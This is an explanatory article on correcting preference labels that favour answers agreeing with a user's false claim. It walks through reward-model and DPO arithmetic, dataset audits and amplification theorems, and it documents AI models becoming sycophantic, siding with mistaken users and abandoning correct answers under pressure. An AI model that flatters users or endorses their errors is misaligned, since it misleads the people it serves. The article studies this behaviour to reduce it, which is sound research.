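# Relabeling preference data in which the preferred answer sides with a mistaken user

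## What are preference labels, and what does it mean to relabel them?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt somebody judged better. Developers of language-model assistants such as ChatGPT collect these judgments in large numbers, partly because people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one themselves. They then train the assistant toward the kind of answer people choose. Relabeling means correcting, deleting or discounting judgments in an existing dataset that appear to be wrong. The wrong labels at issue here rank an answer that sides with a user's factual mistake above one that corrects it.

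After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, partly on preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists three methods in current use: fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches the format of question and reply; training on preferences, which mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it has no such test for a reply to a chatty message about a holiday, so developers rely on preferences for replies of that kind.

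### One comparison and the people who label it

Suppose a user tells an assistant that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help planning a visit to the national parliament there. The assistant writes two answers. In the first, it warmly agrees and sets out an itinerary in Sydney. In the second, it says that the capital is Canberra, where the parliament sits, and offers to plan a trip there instead. A rater reads both and prefers the first.

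The dataset now holds a new comparison, or preference pair, made up of the prompt, the chosen response (the warm one) and the rejected response (the one that mentions Canberra). The pair doesn't include the rater's reason, and *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that this is a general limit of preference labels. The rater may have liked the friendly tone, or may also believe that Sydney is the capital.

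About 40 paid contractors supplied the labels for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so a rater who places one agreeing answer above eight that correct the user produces eight bad labels. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which leaves considerable room for differences in taste and for error. When labelling training data, they were told to put helpfulness to the user first, which makes choosing the cheerful Sydney itinerary understandable. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

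Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compare three other datasets, each labeled by a different group of people. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values, with annotators in five countries. On Chatbot Arena, an open platform, real users vote between two answers, usually from different models. In the Canberra example, an Arena voter may be the same person who thinks that Sydney is the capital. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the author of the prompt also labels the answers than when somebody else does.

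Companies also train models on users' reactions to single answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the training signal. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and it began withdrawing the update within days.

A language model can also do the labelling. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) took 155,577 comparisons that Arena users had voted on and used a second set of labels for the same answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. An AI judge does not necessarily remove the problem. In one experiment in *From Constitutions to Control*, Gemma, another Google model, judged answers using the written principles that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Those principles explicitly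 discourage sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's preferences still rewarded it.

### From labels to scores, and from scores to behaviour

Raters cannot assess every answer that an assistant produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a given prompt and response.

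A formula has to connect these scores to the labels, and a popular choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out along with the rest of the standard procedure. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the leader about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

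Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the labels in the dataset. The loss on one comparison, which training tries to reduce, is −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)). Suppose the reward model initially scores the Canberra answer 1.5 and the Sydney answer 0.5. It then gives the recorded label, a win for Sydney, a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If the rater had picked Canberra, the loss would have been 0.31. Training reduces the loss of 1.31 by raising the Sydney answer's score relative to the Canberra answer's, which pushes a reward model that had the order right toward getting it wrong. One comparison among tens of thousands will not move the scores far, but many that push in the same direction could.

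Developers then use the scores to train the assistant. The assistant writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant diverges from its starting model, because the scores are reliable only for answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Some developers skip this training and instead have the model write several answers to a question, then show the user only the highest-scoring one. Either way, if agreeing with mistaken users tends to score higher than correcting them, agreement can become more common, including on prompts no rater saw.

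Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It trains the assistant itself to raise the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a response's score becomes a multiple of the log of the ratio of its probability under the assistant to its probability under the starting model. A bad label therefore affects the assistant's training directly.

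### When a comparison is faulty

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use "sycophancy" for any case in which a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways, including flattering feedback on a poem. Shapira and colleagues formalise a narrower sense, agreement with a user's stance when that stance is false. The narrower sense suits relabeling better, because anyone proposing to overrule a rater needs a fact to justify it.

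The user doesn't have to state the claim directly. The question "When did Sydney become the capital of Australia?" contains the same mistake as the statement that Sydney is the capital, and an answer that gives a date endorses it. In a longer conversation, the claim may emerge over several messages, so that the last one seems to contain no mistake when read alone.

An agreeing response endorses the user's claim, and a correcting response disputes it. Shapira and colleagues call a comparison with one of each a mixed pair. A comparison is faulty if it is a mixed pair, the user's claim is false, and the label prefers the agreeing response.

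| The user | Chosen response | Rejected response | What the comparison is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says Sydney is the capital | Agrees | Says it is Canberra | Faulty comparison |
| Says Sydney is the capital | Says it is Canberra | Agrees | Mixed pair with a sound label |
| Says Sydney is the capital | Agrees warmly | Agrees curtly | Not a mixed pair |
| Says Canberra is the capital | Agrees | Says it is Sydney | Sound label, since the user is right |
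| Asks for the capital and claims nothing | Says it is Sydney | Says it is Canberra | Ordinary factual error |

Relabeling cannot fix some bad training data, such as the pair in which both responses agree with the mistaken user. Neither response mentions Canberra, so swapping the labels would only teach the reward model to prefer a curt false answer to a warm one.

An ordinary factual error is easy to confuse with the faulty comparison, because in both the label favours an answer that names Sydney as the capital. But if the user has claimed nothing, the answer cannot be deferring to anybody, so Shapira and colleagues leave such failures of competence out of their definition. There is good evidence that models defer to users' mistakes even when they have the relevant knowledge. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested models on plainly incorrect sums,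 which they rejected when the user gave no opinion and accepted once the user endorsed them. Sharma and colleagues found the same thing with 15 famous poems whose authors the assistants could name correctly. When asked to analyse a poem that the user had credited to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the wrong name. Better facts alone would not have helped in either case, though they might well cure an ordinary error.

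The definition depends on what the responses say and which one is labelled as preferred, not on the rater's motives. A rater who has never heard of Canberra and a rater who knows the correct answer but likes a friendly tone produce the same faulty comparison. The definition can therefore be applied even though the dataset does not record motives.

Many claims can't be sorted into true and false. The grading scheme of Bhattacharjee and colleagues has seven categories for what a user says: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable. Only invalid claims, those that evidence refutes, clearly fit the definition of a faulty comparison. Someone who reports having felt ignored at work, or who takes a side on a question that divides experts, has not made a mistake that a relabeler can look up. Some responses are also hard to classify. An answer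 that plans the Sydney trip without mentioning the capital neither explicitly agrees with the user nor corrects them, and reasonable people could put it on either side. Still, clear cases do occur in real data. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found labels favouring the more validating response to some kinds of invalid claim.

### Flipping, dropping and downweighting

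*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) benchmarks 13 methods for cleaning preference data. It divides cleaning into two steps, identifying unreliable comparisons and then treating them. A comparison identified as faulty can be treated in three ways.

- Flipping swaps the chosen and rejected responses, so that training now favours the Canberra answer.
- Dropping deletes the comparison, so that the reward model learns nothing from it in either direction.
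- Downweighting leaves the label as it stands but reduces the comparison's share in the training loss.

Strictly speaking, only flipping changes a label, though all three can repair a dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a very large collection of comparisons, flipped labels on a large scale. Its curation process set aside pairs in which human or AI checkers thought the rejected response was better, then returned them to training with the two responses swapped. The checks concerned quality in general and did not single out agreement with mistaken users.

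Downweighting is easiest to see in the loss itself. Driss and colleagues multiply the loss on each comparison by a weight of zero or more and add up the results:

total loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0.2 on the Canberra comparison would leave it a fifth of its normal pull toward the Sydney answer, and a weight of 0 would drop the comparison. No such weight can reverse the pull, which requires flipping the label. A person doesn't have to judge each comparison to set its weight. Driss and colleagues learn the weights automatically by estimating how much each training example helps or harms the finished reward model on a small set of trusted data.

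The three treatments have different effects, but all are meant to remove the fault before the reward model learns it, while keeping the dataset developers have already paid for and what its sound comparisons can teach about clarity, tone and usefulness. A developer could instead collect new labels under better instructions, but that means paying raters again. Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the labels alone and correcting the scores afterwards, by subtracting a penalty whenever a response agrees with a false claim. Their approach needs a detector of such agreement that stays reliable throughout training, while the assistant's answers keep changing and may drift toward whatever the detector misses. A relabeler also has to recognise agreement, but in a fixed set of answers, with time to check the doubtful ones by hand.

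## How often does the preferred answer side with a mistaken user?

When one answer wrongly agrees with the user and the other doesn't, human raters pick the agreeable one a little more than half the time in two well-known datasets, and almost exactly half the time in a third. In the AI-generated comparisons used to train OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the agreeable answer is preferred only about one time in ten. The datasets do differ, but researchers also define agreement differently, and both affect how many labels a developer could usefully correct.

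### An early regression on Anthropic's data

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of agreement in the part of HH-RLHF where crowdworkers had judged helpfulness. They drew 15,000 comparisons at random and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more empathetic and which better matched the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a logistic regression to find out which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

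P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if neither has more. Each α is the weight of that feature in the raters' choices, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The regression was Bayesian. It started from the assumption that every weight is close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, so a feature got a large weight only if the data supported one.

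The 23 features predicted 71.3% of the choices that Sharma and colleagues held back for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

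These weights are hard to convert into a count of faulty comparisons. Suppose, for illustration, that matching the user's beliefs has a weight of 0.24. An answer with only that advantage would win 56% of the time. But the answer that plans a trip to parliament in Sydney is also less truthful, and if truthfulness has the same weight, the two effects cancel and its chances fall to 50%. The regression estimates the effect of agreement with everything else equal, but in a faulty comparison the answers always differ in truthfulness. The weight also reflects cases where the user is right, such as when a rater sensibly prefers an answer agreeing that Canberra is the capital.

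### Human choices in three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta assessed the user's claims as well as the answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 41,783 graded instances: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. Annotators for Community Alignment choose among four answers at a time, so each choice yields three pairs, for a total of 32,891 pairs from that dataset.

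Gemini 3 Flash rated every answer on a seven-point scale of agreeableness, from a strong challenge through neutral to explicit validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then counted how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Tie | Preferred answer less agreeable | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
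| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties are the most common result in all three datasets. Preferred answers are more agreeable on balance, but even in HH-RLHF, where the gap is widest, the less agreeable answer is preferred a quarter of the time. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded part of the data, preferred answers were still more agreeable on balance in every dataset, although the graders often disagreed about individual pairs.

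Much of the gap comes from cases where the user is right, and preferring the agreeable answer in those cases is not a fault. The next table breaks down the net gap by the kind of claim the user made.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
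| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The bottom row, which covers invalid moral or interpersonal claims, matters most for relabeling. Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by a wider margin for these claims than for any other kind in the table. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred it only slightly, and Community Alignment's annotators leaned towards the less validating answer. These figures need some care because Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted each example by its worst claim, and the average example contains more than two claims. An "invalid, moral" example may therefore combine a false statement of fact with a moral judgment that nobody could refute.

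Results also vary with the user's manner and the stakes of the claim. When a Chatbot Arena user had made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the less validating answer won 3.5 points more often. In HH-RLHF, the more validating answer still led by 6.7 points in such cases. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

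Among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, the more validating answer led by 10.1 points when the user had made an invalid factual claim and by 3.4 points when the claim was valid. The estimate for invalid claims is rough because it rests on only 375 pairs, from about 125 choices. Still, a dataset with a small average gap can have a larger one when the user is mistaken, which is the case a relabeler cares about.

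Agreeableness is a matter of degree, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used a yes-or-no measure. Their grader flags an answer for inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correction. In HH-RLHF, the grader flagged only the preferred answer in 8.8% of pairs and only the other answer in 6.4%. The figures were 10.9% and 8.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. Among pairs with exactly one flagged answer, the preferred answer was the flagged one about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

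On this measure, raters picked the answer without the fault about half the time. This is weak evidence that people generally reward flattery, but it isn't reassuring, because raters would ideally pick that answer most of the time.

The same raters were better at rejecting answers that made the opposite mistake, challenging a user who was right. The preferred answer was less likely to do this than the rejected one in all three datasets, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment. Some of the labels that favour agreement are therefore worth keeping.

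### OLMo 3's AI-generated comparisons

No human chose between the answers in most of OLMo 3's preference dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes its roughly 260,000 comparisons. For 125,000, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer, so the label shows only which model wrote the text. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are conversations of several turns.

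Blank and colleagues had another model, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, read every comparison without telling it which answer had been chosen. It judged whether the user's last message conveyed a stance and whether that stance was true, false or unverifiable, then rated how strongly each answer endorsed it on a scale from 0 to 1. Neutral requests and text pasted in only for translation did not count as stances. A score of 0.75 or more counted as agreement and 0.25 or less as disagreement. A comparison in which one answer agrees and the other disagrees is called a mixed pair.

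| The user's stance | Comparisons | Mixed pairs | Mixed pairs won by the agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5,650 | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Unverifiable | 5,616 | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 8,788 | 3,761 | 10.6% |

These labels closely track whether the user was right. The answer that agreed with the user usually won when the user was right and usually lost when the user was wrong. When nobody could tell whether the user was right, it won about half the time. Blank and colleagues would have missed this pattern if they had reported only an average over all prompts, because chosen and rejected answers agree with users about equally often overall (5.9% and 6.4% of the time).

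The difference in size between the two Qwen models probably explains much of the pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen3-32B answered 79% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-0.6B answered 42%. A model that doesn't know Canberra is the capital of Australia is less able to correct a user who says it is Sydney. If the small model wrote the rejected answer, the label will favour correction even if nobody checked for sycophancy.

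Blank and colleagues also searched the longer conversations for cases in which a user disputes a correct answer and the assistant gives in. A keyword search followed by an AI check found 11 conversations in which the user corrected a point of fact. The chosen answer did not give in to a mistaken user in any of them. Yet the model trained on this dataset became more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, so a low count of faulty comparisons does not guarantee that a model will keep its correct answers when users dispute them.

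### Sympathy and accepted premises

Many requests for advice contain no claim that a relabeler could check, but an answer can still be too eager to please. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define the problem as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain. They look for five behaviours: comforting the user without any criticism, endorsing the user's conduct, hedging, suggesting ways to cope where action is needed, and accepting the user's framing of the question. In one example, a longboarder who has had bad falls and near misses with cars asks how to become more fearless. An answer that only offers tips accepts this framing, whereas one that calls the fear reasonable and protective challenges it.

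To see whether preference data rewards such behaviour, Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice from three datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest coping instead of action. A later version of the study extends the comparison to four datasets, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences it found as significant but small.

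The result on framing is the most relevant to relabeling, since a user's mistaken premise is part of the framing. Greater warmth in preferred answers is weaker evidence of a fault, because an assistant can comfort someone and correct them in the same reply.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of activity inside the model that distinguishes agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing with it, then measured how strongly various training datasets evoke it. In two of three model families, preference datasets evoked it about as strongly on average as collections of example answers did. By this measure, preference data is not unusually sycophantic, but the comparison doesn't show how many labels are faulty.

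### Why the audits give different answers

The studies disagree partly because they define agreement with the user differently. The answer that plans the Sydney trip without mentioning the capital is a borderline case. Under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scheme, leaving out a needed correction can count as inappropriate agreement. Blank and colleagues told their judge to give a score of 0.5 to an answer that neither endorses nor contradicts the user, which would exclude the comparison from their mixed pairs. The Meta flag also covers more kinds of claim. It can apply to an answer that endorses an unsupported or contested claim, while the 10.6% from OLMo 3 covers only stances that the judge considered false.

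The studies also start from different pools of comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues discarded every example in which the user made no claim, so their rate of faults is higher than the rate in the full dataset. Blank and colleagues kept every comparison, and the user took a stance in only 13% of them.

Raters had different tasks in each of the three human datasets, and half the labels in OLMo 3's dataset reflect only the size of the model that wrote the answer. The users' messages also differ. In HH-RLHF, 92% of the examples involve a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, where moral questions and users' claims about themselves are more common. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seem unwilling to hear criticism. Because the datasets differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the labelling instructions. That would require different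 groups of raters to label the same answers.

### How much is open to correction

According to the published counts for OLMo 3, the agreeing answer won 10.6% of the 3,761 mixed pairs on false stances, so about 400 comparisons, or 0.15% of the dataset, are faulty. This estimate may be slightly low, because the three classes of stance in the table cover only 20,054 of the 33,123 comparisons in which the user took a stance, and some of the others may also involve false claims. But even if every remaining mixed pair that the agreeing answer won were faulty, the share would stay below 0.7%.

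For the human datasets, the rate can only be estimated as a range. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer was flagged in 8.8% of the examples with a claim. Those cases make up 3.2% of all examples if Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled the full 50,000, and a larger share, up to 8.8%, if they sampled fewer.

| Dataset | Comparisons where the preferred answer alone agrees inappropriately |
|---|---|
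| HH-RLHF | 3.2% to 8.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 2.8% to 10.9% |
| Community Alignment | 1.4% to 6.6% |
| OLMo 3, false stances only | about 0.15% |

Some of the flagged comparisons in the first three rows concern contested or unsupported claims rather than clear factual mistakes, and the Meta grader flags somewhat more answers than human annotators do. A developer correcting only clear factual mistakes would therefore probably find fewer cases than these ranges suggest. But in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, even 1% would be 1,000 labels that train a model to side with mistaken users.

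A larger number of comparisons may be impossible to fix by relabeling because both answers wrongly agree with the user. Among the pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena that all three graders scored, Gemini 3 Flash flagged 42% of individual answers for this, but only about 17% of pairs in those two datasets contain one flagged and one unflagged answer. If both figures hold across the data, both answers wrongly agree with the user in roughly a third of the pairs. The true share may well be lower, since the other two graders flagged 31% and 32% of answers. To teach correction from those prompts, a developer would have to add a new answer that disputes the user's claim.

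## How do such labels teach a reward model to favour agreement?

If raters even slightly favour agreement, a reward model fitted to their choices will tend to score agreeing answers higher, and later training can turn that small difference into a large change in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues work out the theory in two stages, first from raters' choices to the reward model's scores, then from those scores to the assistant's behaviour.

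### Why only mixed pairs count

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and raters compare many answers. Comparing two answers that agree with the user teaches the reward model which of them to score higher, perhaps the warmer one, but not whether either should score higher than an answer that names Canberra. The model learns that only from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other names Canberra. Without mixed pairs, adding ten points to the score of every agreeing answer would leave the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair.

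Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' bias on mixed pairs alone. For each pair, let P be the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer. The log-odds of agreement, ln(P / (1 − P)), are zero when raters split evenly, positive when agreement usually wins and negative when it usually loses. The bias statistic for a prompt is the average of these log-odds:

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

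The average gives more weight to answers that the starting model (the assistant before preference training) is more likely to write, so an answer it would almost never write barely affects B.

B describes a lean toward whatever the user said, whichever side of an issue that is. For example, raters might favour "Sydney" when one user says Sydney and "Melbourne" when another says Melbourne. So a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of a question can still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

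### From raters' choices to scores

The main theorem about reward models is that agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when B is positive. It rests on three assumptions. First, the reward model has unlimited training data, so its training reflects the true value of every P rather than a sample of votes. Second, the model can assign any score to any answer. Third, raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, meaning that some set of scores would reproduce every P.

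Under these assumptions, the loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability for each pair matches the raters' probability. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of P corresponds to a score difference of ln(P / (1 − P)). The agreeing answer's lead in each mixed pair therefore equals its log-odds of winning, and its average lead equals B in both size and sign.

If raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the reward gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. The human datasets would give gaps of 0.32 for HH-RLHF, where raters picked the wrongly agreeing answer 58% of the time, 0.20 for Chatbot Arena (55%) and zero for Community Alignment (50%). For OLMo 3's comparisons, where agreement won 10.6% of mixed pairs on false stances, the gap would be −2.13, which strongly favours correction. These conversions are rough because they assume the same preference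 rate for every pair in a dataset.

More labels from the same raters would not remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain why in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, where they discuss raters working under stress. Independent errors around a stable judgement average out as a dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have yet to test their hypothesis about stress, but the statistical point applies to any consistent bias. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, 100 votes on a pair will usually show a rate between 50% and 70%, and 10,000 votes a rate between 59% and 61%. The extra votes only make the reward model's estimate of the bias more precise.

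Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing and two correcting answers. Raters usually prefer the first correcting answer to the second, the second to one of the agreeing answers, and that agreeing answer to the first correcting answer. No set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences. In this case B is 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing answers about 0.07 lower on average.

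Another theorem limits how far the gap can fall below B. If the raters' and the reward model's probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, each percentage point of average error in the reward model's predictions can lower the gap by at most 0.11. With B at 0.41, the gap is sure to still favour agreement as long as the average error stays below about 3.6 percentage points.

### Why counting wins can mislead

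B depends on how lopsided each comparison is as well as how often agreement wins, so an auditor who only counts wins can misjudge it. In a hypothetical example, ten equally likely agreeing answers are each compared with the same correcting answer. Nine are decent itineraries for Sydney, and raters pick each of them 55% of the time. The tenth is garbled and loses 99.9% of the time. Agreement is the favourite in nine of the ten comparisons, but those nine each have log-odds of only 0.20, while the tenth has log-odds of −6.91. The average is about −0.51, so the reward model scores agreeing answers lower on average than the correcting answer.

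B can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. If they choose it 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they choose it about 54% of the time overall, but B is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that B can be negative at any overall share below 100%. The 58% in HH-RLHF and the 55% in Chatbot Arena are therefore evidence of a positive B, but not proof.

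### From scores to behaviour

For the second stage, Shapira and colleagues assume that training finds the best possible compromise between high scores and the penalty for diverging from the starting model. That compromise has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap). The gap is the agreeing score minus the correcting score, and β is the optimization strength, which is larger when the penalty is weaker.

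With β set to 2, the gap of 0.41 from a 60% win rate gives a multiplier of e^0.81, or 2.25. A starting model that agrees with the mistaken user 30% of the time has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Training multiplies those odds by 2.25, to 0.96, so the assistant agrees about 49% of the time. With β at 5, it would agree 76% of the time, which is more often than the 60% rate at which raters chose agreement. If raters had instead picked the correcting answer 60% of the time, training with β at 2 would have lowered agreement from 30% to 16%.

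In the ideal case, the same arithmetic applies to DPO.

The size of the change also depends on the starting model's uncertainty. In the next table, the gap stays at 0.41 and β at 2.

| Agreement before training | Agreement after training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | +1.2 points |
| 10% | 20.0% | +10.0 points |
| 30% | 49.1% | +19.1 points |
| 50% | 69.2% | +19.2 points |
| 90% | 95.3% | +5.3 points |
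| 99% | 99.6% | +0.6 points |

A model that almost always names Canberra, whatever the user says, produces few agreeing answers for training to promote. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. This is true only under moderate optimization pressure, because training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor whatever their starting value. With β at 10, the model that initially agreed 1% of the time would agree 37% of the time.

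When scores vary within each group, the average gap reliably predicts the direction of change only if optimization is weak. As β grows, the result depends more on the highest-scoring answers and less on the average. In the earlier example of nine decent itineraries and one garbled one, if the starting model agrees 30% of the time, agreement falls to about 29% when β is 0.1, as the negative average predicts. When β is 2, it rises to about 37%, because training has almost eliminated the garbled answer and now favours the nine that narrowly beat the correction. At that β, the number of wins predicts the direction better than the average does.

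Best-of-N selection shows the user only the highest-scoring of N answers, so only the ranking of the scores matters. If the model agrees with the mistaken user 30% of the time and every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, however slightly, the user sees a correction only when all N answers are corrections. With four answers, that happens 24% of the time, so agreement rises from 30% to 76%.

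### Do public reward models score agreement higher?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adding that they think it can. In others the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

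For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. On those prompts, training on the scores would push an assistant towards agreeing with the user's mistake instead of correcting it.

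This share may be a somewhat inaccurate measure of agreement bias. The two instructions probably changed the tone and length of the responses as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for tone or length. One of their prompt templates also has the user suggest the correct answer, and it accounts for 1,817 of the 8,339 prompts they list. If the share includes those prompts, some of the higher scores for agreement were deserved.

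They then checked whether the gaps predicted behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether agreeing answers had the higher average score, and applied best-of-N selection to fresh answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the scores had favoured it and less common on the others. This direction is not surprising, because the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers, but the result does show that gaps measured on answers written to instruction can carry over to answers a model writes without such instructions. The model that wrote the fresh answers also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before, although that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

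In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing, which ruled out ignorance as an explanation for later errors. They then added a suggestion from the user and checked which answer scored highest. An ideal reward model would score the suggested answer highest 0% of the time when it was wrong and 100% of the time when it was correct.

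| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute for AI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa, an older model | 63% | 60% |

The DeBERTa model favoured agreement about equally often whether users were right or wrong, even though it had ranked the correct answer first on all of these questions. The newer models did better, but even the best of them favoured agreement with a wrong suggestion about a quarter of the time.

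The three Skywork models come from the project that flipped labels on a large scale in a general search for errors, yet they still side with mistaken users on 24% to 43% of these questions. They share a training pipeline and differ only in the underlying language model, so the labels alone do not determine the size of the bias. In the idealized theory they would, because every reward model fitted to the same choices ends up with the same gaps.

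### What the theory implies for relabeling

These experiments all started from trained reward models, and none of them measured B in a set of labels or changed any labels. They therefore support the claim that a reward model's scores affect behaviour. Relabeling depends on the claim that labels affect those scores, which still rests on the theorems and their assumptions.

Unlimited data is the least realistic assumption. The theory treats each prompt separately, as though many raters had judged every pair of answers to it. A typical dataset has one label per pair and only a few answers per prompt, so nobody can calculate B for the Sydney message alone. The reward model has to generalise from other prompts, including those on which the user is right.

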